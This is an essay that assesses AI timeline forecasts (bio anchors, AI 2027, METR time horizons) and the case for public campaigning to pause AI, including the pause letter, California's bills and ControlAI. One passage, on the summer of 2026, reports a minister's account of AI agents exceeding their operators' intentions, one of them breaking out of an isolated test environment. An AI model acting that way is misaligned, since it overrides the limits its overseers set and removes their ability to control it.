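The three horizon anchors differ because training a network takes far more computation per round of feedback when the feedback comes after a month-long task than when it comes after a second. The weights on all the anchors add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

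Her median date was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. She asked readers not to spread the main graphics on social media, because the report might contain errors and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it by 2036 to 35%. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to her model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

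### The rate that was too low

Both dates now look late. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI figures, which John Crox used in 2025 to grade Davidson's model, put the real gain at about 200%, or a tripling. Spending and hardware also grew somewhat faster than expected. As a result, effective computing power, which adjusts for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

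Alexander puts the distance to cross at about twelve factors of ten, so

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth)

At 3.6-fold annual growth, covering this distance takes about 22 years, while at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so the rest of the error accounts for only about one year. Alexander notes that the forecast would also barely change if it kept only the medium-horizon anchor, although the anchors attracted most of the ridicule. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox entered Epoch's figures.

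Cotra based the low rate mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because she expected researchers to find it harder to improve a broad ability than to improve scores on a benchmark they could target directly. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on the other three main inputs.

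The blogger nostalgebraist quoted that admission as a reason for distrust. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who correctly expected faster progress in algorithms, also thought the model was overconfident because it used single figures instead of ranges for important inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led a rival forecast, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as an argument against the whole method, because if a model can produce either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster is choosing the date by intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2021 that if existing AI methods were too slow, researchers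 would find a new one well before 2050. Existing methods turned out to be fast enough, so he was right to expect an earlier date, though so far AI has advanced without a new method.

Cotra's report was a shaky model because a plausible change to one input moved its forecast for advanced AI by about nine years. Publishing it was not an error, since she identified the weakest input and let readers change it. But a funder would have been wrong to plan as if advanced AI could not arrive before the 2040s, and the report contained enough information to show why.

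### AI 2027 and the shape of a curve

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Alexander as a co-author. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company during 2027 and then becomes superintelligent before the year ends.

The timeline relied heavily on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecasters extended the trend to the horizon they thought an AI would need to replace programmers. They also gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument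 for this is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

To see how much the shape matters, suppose the horizon is one hour in March 2025 and the first doubling takes five months.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2029 | January 2028 |
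| A hundred working years | July 2032 | September 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 5/0.1, or 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in May 2029. Raising the requirement from one working year to a hundred delays the forecast date by only eight months, compared with almost three years at a constant doubling rate.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the form of the curve drove the result and that the forecasters had not justified it. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He had also updated the model on June 8, eleven days earlier, which met some of the objections, though titotal thought most still stood. The forecasters defended theirs as the least bad model available, and said that publishing it let others criticize and improve it. *The practical value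 of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that such models are still useful for people who have to plan.

Evidence against the steep curve came quickly. In August, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, meaning it completed tasks of that length four times in five. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve projected a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

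Their own forecasts moved later and then earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automated, then superintelligence | During 2027 |
| December 2025 | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its coding AI | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
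| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth was superexponential. titotal had objected to the treatment of growth more than a year earlier. The forecasters then added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

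### Both forecasts in late 2026

METR's evidence about Anthropic caused the November revision. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

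A surprise of that size shows that the August model was wrong, but Lifland and colleagues could not determine which part was wrong. Outsiders can't easily help, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson, who built the successor to Cotra's model, also shortened his timelines a lot after METR's assessment. But he became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after AI had automated AI research, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

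The time-horizon data are less redacted. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks have changed since then, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, it fits both a constant doubling time of 4.2 months and the accelerating curve in the example above, which reaches 29 hours in November 2026. The constant rate would reach tasks of a working year in January 2029 and the accelerating curve would reach them a year earlier, so twenty months of data have not settled titotal's objection.

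The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so fast growth across the first range is a poor guide to later growth.

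Forecasts are hard to correct from noisy data. In January 2026, for example, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that much too conservative because METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. By November the measured horizon was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

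A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's estimates were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

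Cotra's forecast was too late because she set the rate of algorithmic progress too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred because its horizon curve was too steep. In late 2025 its authors moved their forecasts later, but the new forecasts had AI speeding up research later than it did. Even if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the scenario predicted, that won't show that its curve was right.

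### Who acted on the forecasts?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting long timelines guide its funding, partly, he believes, because of Cotra's estimate. A defender replied that such beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. The defender argued that people who think AI will probably come late still tend to act as if it will come early, because they can do more about an early arrival. Neither of them named a grant that Open Philanthropy made, refused or delayed because of Cotra's report. The $30 million grant to OpenAI came three years before the report.

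Cotra's own figures suggest that moving her median forecast ten years earlier should have had a modest effect on many projects. A project due to finish in 2036 had an 85% chance of being done before advanced AI arrived under her 2020 forecast and a 65% chance under her 2022 forecast. Its value therefore fell by less than a quarter, which would change a close ranking of projects but not a clear one. Projects that needed until 2050 lost a fifth of their value, because their chance of being in time fell from 50% to 40%. The revision mattered most to people who had assumed there was no hurry.

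Titotal reported seeing people base life decisions on the *AI 2027* model and objected to it, but did not say how many had done so or what they had changed. The best-documented link between the forecast and plans is the forecasters' own advocacy. In November, Lifland and colleagues used the 2027 date to argue that AI companies should urgently pause or slow down, preferably together. Their forecast clearly informed that advice, but they also thought that companies were not on track to make such systems safe, and a later date would not have removed that worry.

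### Too long or too short?

A donor can lose as much useful work by expecting advanced AI too soon as by expecting it too late. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and spending four times as much in a year produces only twice as much work. The table shows the total work done before AI arrives, where $100 million spent in one year produces ten units.

| Spending plan | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 years |
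|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million a year for 20 years | 35 | 71 | 141 |
| $100 million a year for 10 years | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| $200 million a year for 5 years | 71 | 71 | 71 |

A donor who plans for advanced AI to arrive in 20 years achieves half as much as the best plan would have if it arrives in five. The same is true of a donor who plans for five years if it takes 20. The middle plan always achieves at least 70% of the best result, so a donor who doubts the forecasts loses less by choosing it.

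Spending too slowly is probably the worse mistake, because nobody can go back and fund research that should have started five years earlier. Someone who has spent too fast can still slow down or raise more money when AI doesn't arrive as forecast. Research that needs stronger models is a partial exception, because doing it too early may waste the money.

For other decisions, expecting AI too soon can do more harm than expecting it too late. A student who drops out may not be able to return, and a founder who believes the race is nearly over has a reason to hurry, which makes everyone else hurry too. One participant in the argument about Open Philanthropy recalled a private talk in 2018 where two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous.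 The secrecy may have slowed the race a little, but it also kept other donors from learning that people they trusted expected AI early.

Someone deciding today whether to fund a three-year training program faces the same disagreement. The program has at most a 35% to 65% chance of finishing before AI can do all white-collar work if Lifland and colleagues are right, and perhaps a 90% chance if Naam is right. A donor who gives the two views equal weight, using 50% for the first, should expect about 70% of the program's value. This favors shorter programs of similar quality, but a three-year program twice as good as the alternative would still be worth funding.

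## Was it a mistake to campaign in public for a pause, or to have stayed quiet before?

A donor who doubts that safety research will be ready in time has another option, which is to help persuade companies or governments to slow AI down. For years most people in AI safety avoided doing this in public. They expected little from voters and lawmakers, and feared that attention would bring hype, a backlash or a partisan fight. Since 2023 others have campaigned openly for a pause or a ban, arguing that a chance of binding limits is worth those risks. Hardly anyone on either side gave numbers, so these are expected-value arguments in words. Both have the same form:

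value of campaigning = chance of binding limits × risk the limits remove − expected harm from hype and backlash

Suppose limits on AI would lower existential risk by two percentage points, while publicity has a 10% chance of attracting a new competitor who raises the risk by half a point. The expected harm is 0.05 points. If the campaign has a 2% chance of success, its expected benefit is 0.04 points and it is better to keep quiet. At 5%, the benefit is 0.1 points and it is better to speak up. Two people who agree about AI could therefore disagree about campaigning because they guessed differently about whether lawmakers would listen, which few people had tried to find out before 2023.

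### Why the field kept quiet

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that preferred long blog posts and closed-door meetings to the mass media, partly for fear that hype would set off a race toward superintelligence. There was a precedent for this fear. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014 and was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

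Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, spent months collecting her colleagues' other reasons for not trying to slow AI down, and published them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some thought a slowdown would mainly restrain American companies and the most careful ones, so reckless rivals would win. Some thought coordinating the whole world was hopeless, or that regulators would not understand the technology. Others worried about offending AI researchers whose goodwill they needed. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, predicted that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety field as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

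Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that people were treating any delay short of forever as worthless, even though eight billion people could use the extra year to work on the problem and politics can change a lot in that time. She also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A, whose human trials American regulators banned for about three decades. Few of these had backers as rich as the AI companies, but they show that people do sometimes restrain useful technologies.

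Much of the case for silence depended on the fear of losing a race, which Grace examined with some simple games. In one of them, two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. One player's average results are:

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
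| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player waits** | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's game, the best choice is to copy the rival. But she stressed that she had made up the payoffs, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the typical machine-learning researcher in the survey she cites put that chance at 5% to 10%. However, the game treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times worse, the threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Anyone whose estimate lies between 8% and 90% should then want both sides to wait, but should still build if the rival does. For such a person, stopping alone is pointless but an enforceable agreement is valuable, which is an argument for campaigning.

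Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival did no safety work. The best strategy in that model was still to put everything into safety, because the rival could use half of the results. Grace did not trust these models much, and said she was undecided about whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise. She complained that people had dismissed the whole subject with so little thought.

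### The letter of March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk launched xAI the same year.

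Even if every lab had complied, the pause might have achieved little. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so six months would hardly have delayed the leading company. Its rivals could have spent the pause catching up with GPT-4 without violating it.

The companies' leaders remained willing to talk about extinction after the letter, though the quieter camp might have predicted otherwise. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, grew out of commitments made there.

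Nobody has shown that any government acted because of the letter, and none imposed the moratorium it asked for. The letter had also called for auditing and public funding for safety research, but this is weak evidence that it led to the summit, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject and GPT-4 would have kept it one. The letter probably did help to make the risk of extinction respectable to discuss.

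### Seventeen experts and two opposite complaints

In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked what big mistakes the field had made. Three thought that advocating a pause was a mistake, and three thought the field had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and policy. Not every interview covered both subjects, so these equal counts don't show that the field was evenly split. The two views are also compatible, because someone can regret not lobbying earlier and still think a pause is the wrong thing to lobby for.

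Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that motivated reasoning had led people to decide that the best way to save the world was the technical work they happened to enjoy. Jamie Bernardi pointed to a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in coordination. If Elmore is right, many people never weighed the odds of a campaign, and they came up with the expected-value argument for silence afterwards.

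Nora Belrose, a critic of a pause, argued that it would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push AI research to places with looser rules, and make progress more sudden when the pause ended.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

Belrose's last objection to a pause is based on the overhang argument, which Paul Christiano had used to defend speeding AI up. When the pause ended, developers could put all the accumulated chips and money into a much bigger model, and society would have less time to react to each new ability. Grace had called the case for speeding up plausible but also plausibly wrong.

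The size of the jump depends on what keeps growing during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew at least fourfold a year before and after the letter. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use grew about 2.3-fold a year, and the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 1.3-fold. The table applies those rates to a one-year pause.

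| What keeps growing during the pause | Size of the jump afterwards | Lost progress recovered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including training budgets | 4-fold | 12 months |
| The stock of chips | 2.3-fold | about 7 months |
| Only the computing power a dollar buys | 1.3-fold | about 2 months |

The first row holds only if chipmakers produce as many chips as they would have without a pause, but production responds strongly to demand. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and more than three times that in the next, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips. If investors believed that a pause would last for years, many would stop paying for chips, and the stockpile would be smaller. A six-month pause would not change orders much, especially since companies also need chips to run the models they have already trained.

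The first row also requires someone to pay for the leap. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year. Larger budgets therefore explain more of the growth than cheaper chips do. Investors approved those budgets after seeing what the previous model could do, and a pause would take away that encouragement. Google could probably afford a leap anyway, but a startup might not be able to.

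Better algorithms make the argument stronger, because a pause that covers only large training runs would not stop researchers from experimenting on small models. If those experiments went on tripling the efficiency of training each year, algorithms and cheaper chips alone would recover slightly more than half of the lost progress.

The overhang argument is a poor objection to the 2023 letter. Available computing power grows fourfold a year, so it would only double in six months, whereas GPT-4 took dozens of times as much as GPT-3. The danger is more serious for a longer pause, but limiting chip production as well as training, or lifting the limits gradually, can reduce it. The argument therefore gives campaigners a much stronger reason to ask for a different kind of pause than to stay silent.

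### California's bill

California soon provided a better test of whether lawmakers would accept binding rules. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if their negligence caused a catastrophe. The bill would have bound companies that had so far made only voluntary promises, though it would not have paused development.

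Both houses of California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 by wide margins, over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025.

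The causes are easier to separate here than for the pause letter. Without ChatGPT, California's legislature is unlikely to have spent 2024 on this subject. But safety advocates helped write the bill, and ChatGPT did not determine what it required. The veto led to the expert group, whose report shaped the weaker law. If the advocates had stayed silent, California might still have passed an AI law, but probably one about deepfakes or hiring software.

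There was also a backlash, and AI investors later funded the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act. It is hard to say how much of the backlash the advocates provoked, since an industry with so much money at stake would have fought any serious regulation. The fight also crossed party lines, as when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

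### ControlAI's briefings

The British campaign group ControlAI tested the old assumption about lawmakers most directly. In December 2024 its staff began cold-emailing politicians and telling those who agreed to meet that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, says policy experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to this message. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and 112 supported its campaign, according to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026).

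Among politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, about half signed, according to a comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author, whose group works with ControlAI. Three in four would be too high, because some politicians signed without a meeting. By May, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members had recruited them at a rate of roughly 94 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of Parliament in a year, but its founders were political insiders and most voters already agreed with them.

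A critic pointed out in February that only 35 of ControlAI's 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. A motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 signatures that month. The critic looked up five of the 35 MPs and found that just one had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

The statement mentions extinction and calls superintelligence a threat to security, but its only request is that the government keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a pause. The signatures refute the prediction that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. They are weaker evidence against the experts' other advice, to ask for smaller steps, because a group asking for more money for the AI Security Institute might have achieved more.

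In March 2026 some supporters, including the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went further and proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined, and bills of this kind seldom become law without its support.

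### The summer of 2026

Between Sobel's amendment and his bill, incidents involving AI agents gave ministers a more urgent reason to pay attention. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had gone beyond what their operators intended, in one case by breaking out of an isolated test environment. Narayan gave these incidents and the models' growing abilities as reasons for the government's actions, which included a new program to respond to such incidents. The statement does not mention any campaign, though ministers rarely credit lobbyists.

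Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, says the public began to talk about superintelligence because of the incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. The March amendment came before both, so they can't explain it, and ControlAI can reasonably be given some of the credit. It is harder to say how much credit ControlAI deserves for the September letter, since many of those 70 lawmakers might not have signed it if the summer had been quiet.

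So far, neither the campaign nor the incidents have led to a British law. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law and a lack of data centers already kept anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought Narayan was overstating the law.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that people in industry and government were also calling for a pause by then.

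The quieter camp's fear of partisan capture has some support, because two leading progressives sponsored the American bill, but the British letter drew Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National politicians. Byrnes's fear of alienating researchers looks exaggerated, because employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, though they may be unusual among their colleagues.

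Two other dangers are harder to dismiss. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might drop extinction for more popular causes, such as opposition to data centers. A 2025 poll offers some support for this, since every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. The other danger is violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. One attack cannot show that campaigning causes violence, and decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, but campaigners should include the possibility in their estimates.

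### Who was wrong, and when

Before ChatGPT, avoiding mass publicity was a defensible choice. A loud campaign in 2016 would have alerted investors that AI might soon be the most powerful technology in the world, and the reaction to Bostrom's book had already shown who might act on that message. Few voters had seen an AI system that made the danger believable. The 2% chance of success in the invented figures at the start was not too pessimistic for those years.

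Neglecting lawmakers is harder to defend. Private briefings create little hype, and a handful of people could have found out in a year whether politicians would listen. Most of the field instead treated a guess about politics as settled. This was an error by the standard applied to the other cases, because the guess was doubtful at the time and the case for ignoring lawmakers depended on it. The harm may have been small, since politicians in 2018 had much less reason to act. One reader of McLean's interviews also argued that the early researchers were so bad at politics that they would have failed or made things worse, but that was a good reason to hire people with political experience.

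ChatGPT strengthened the case for campaigning in public. It made limits more likely, because voters and lawmakers could now see what the technology did. It also removed most of the harm from hype, because investors were already spending billions and a campaign would not alert them to anything new. Anyone who still advised silence in 2024 needed a new argument, and the argument about overhang was not strong enough.

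The pause letter was not a mistake. It took few resources and did no demonstrated harm, although a different demand would have slowed the leading company more.

ControlAI's supporters overstate its value when they call its work among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction, because they counted signatures per employee, not risk removed. Suppose the British campaign cost $3 million, a rough guess for a staff of 9 to 15. At the price donors considered for Bores, $100 million per basis point of risk, the campaign would have to remove 0.03 basis points. A 1% chance of achieving a law or treaty worth three basis points would be enough. That is a modest requirement, and a donor in 2025 could reasonably have expected the campaign to meet it. But the three-basis-point estimate is as untested as the old guess about lawmakers, and the effect would be negative if a badly designed ban gave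 the lead to a less careful country or company.

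## Which checks on the estimates would have caught the errors?

ControlAI tested the old guess about lawmakers by emailing some of them. Other errors also came from guesses someone could have checked, or from effects nobody had written down. Statisticians, forecasters and public planners have developed checks for both problems. Some of these checks would have changed large decisions, but most would only have made a bet smaller.

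### Working on the numbers already in the estimate

Shrinking a rough estimate toward a prior of zero makes a project look less valuable but never harmful, so it changes a decision only when the estimate was close to the funder's standard. For example, if the $19 million that groups spent to help Alex Bores raised his chances by ten percentage points, it cost about $95 million per basis point of risk removed. The standard was $100 million, so almost any markdown would have made the spending fail it. The direct gifts, at $4 million to $5 million per basis point, could have met the standard even after a twentyfold markdown.

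Shrinkage can turn a positive estimate negative only if similar projects do harm on average. Suppose a donor estimates a grant's value at 1, gives that estimate a weight of 0.2, and believes such grants have an average value of −0.5. The adjusted value is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.2. Karnofsky's later view that most work on AI has nearly a 50% chance of doing harm would put the average somewhere near zero, but nobody has a scored record of past AI grants from which to calculate it.

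Another check is to replace each single figure with a range and run the calculation thousands of times. The average often does not change, so a donor who cares only about expected value would make the same decision. The range of results is more useful for deciding whether to investigate before giving. Suppose a grant's effect could be anything from −2 to +4, with every value equally likely, so that it averages 1. A donor who could learn the true effect first, and give only if it was positive, would get 1.33 on average. The information would therefore add 0.33, a third of the grant's average value.

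When Michael Dickens put ranges on the Bores estimate, the recommendation did not change. Ranges would have mattered more to the charities that relied on Sam Bankman-Fried, because a realistic range for next year's income from one cryptocurrency fortune would have included zero. Ranges would also have widened Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now think likely.

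A sensitivity analysis measures how far an input has to move before the recommendation changes. Eric Neyman guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. That guess would have to fall to about 0.1% before the direct gifts missed the $100 million standard. An average member's share of Congress is about 0.2%, so the gifts were worth making even if Bores had only average influence. But if Bores had only average influence, his rival would have done half as much good in the seat, and Bores would have achieved nothing outside Congress, the price rises fortyfold, to between $160 million and $200 million per basis point. This is why Robert Lempert, who works on planning methods at the research organization RAND, recommends looking for the combinations of views that change the ranking of the options.

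The people who avoided politics before 2023 could have used this check. In the invented figures for a publicity campaign, the answer changed at a chance of success somewhere between 2% and 5%. The same calculation for private briefings, which carry less risk of hype, would have depended even more on whether lawmakers would listen. Anyone who noticed this could have spent a few months finding out whether they would.

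### Base rates and other people's odds

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. A forecaster starts from that share and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the current case. The main difficulty is choosing which past cases count as similar, since a candidate can be both a political newcomer, which is a bad sign, and a strong fundraiser, which is a good one.

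Market prices and other forecasters' odds provide a different outside view. The best evidence for using them comes from research on combining forecasts. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote that group forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones. Silver also reported the psychologist Philip Tetlock's view that good forecasters can get some of the same benefit alone by combining different kinds of evidence, as a group would. Much of this evidence concerns elections and other events whose results forecasters can check within a few years, so it is weaker support for combining guesses about extinction, which nobody can score.

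Checking the estimates against other people's odds would have changed little in these cases. Neyman's 30% estimate for Bores in April 2026 already matched the prediction markets. The comments on Carrick Flynn's campaign came mostly from supporters, so their average would also have been optimistic. In FTX's case, a market price was falsely reassuring because Alameda was secretly buying FTX's own token to hold its price up.

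### The Flynn estimate, run again

Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for Flynn shows how useful a base rate can be. Brookings' *How inexperienced candidates and primary challenges are making Republicans the protest party* found that 70% to 80% of primary candidates in House elections from 1990 to 2016 had never held elected office. *Evaluating (in)experience in congressional elections* (Porter and Treul, 2024) reports that such newcomers made up a quarter of newly elected members from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but half from 2016 to 2020.

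In a primary with eight candidates, six of them newcomers, each newcomer has about an 8% chance on average if newcomers win half of such races. At the older rate of a quarter, each has about 4%. These figures are rough, partly because the Brookings count includes hopeless races that experienced politicians avoid.

Some evidence suggests the estimate for Flynn should be lower. Brookings found that newcomers generally did worse against experienced opponents in Democratic primaries than in Republican ones. Hirano and Snyder (2014), in *Primary Elections and the Quality of Elected Officials*, argue that open-seat primaries are especially good at picking strong candidates in the party that usually wins the district.

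Flynn's fundraising is a reason to raise the estimate. *No Experience Required* (Porter and Steelman, 2023) found that from 2016 to 2020 newcomers were more likely to win a primary if they had raised more early money from outside the district. A commenter on Snyder-Beattie's post noted that Flynn reported raising $430,000 in ten days, while Andrea Salinas had raised $174,000 in two months. Doubling Flynn's odds raises the estimate from 8% to about 15%.

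Snyder-Beattie thought that the first $1 million would add two percentage points to the chance of winning. Extra votes matter only in a close race, and a long shot is less likely to be in one, so the rerun scales the gain in proportion to the starting chance. A two-point gain at a 30% chance becomes a one-point gain at 15%.

The rerun also needs a discount for saturation. If each doubling of the total after the first $1 million adds as much as that first million did, the $14 million that Flynn's side actually spent (3.8 doublings) achieves 4.8 times as much as the first million at fourteen times the cost.

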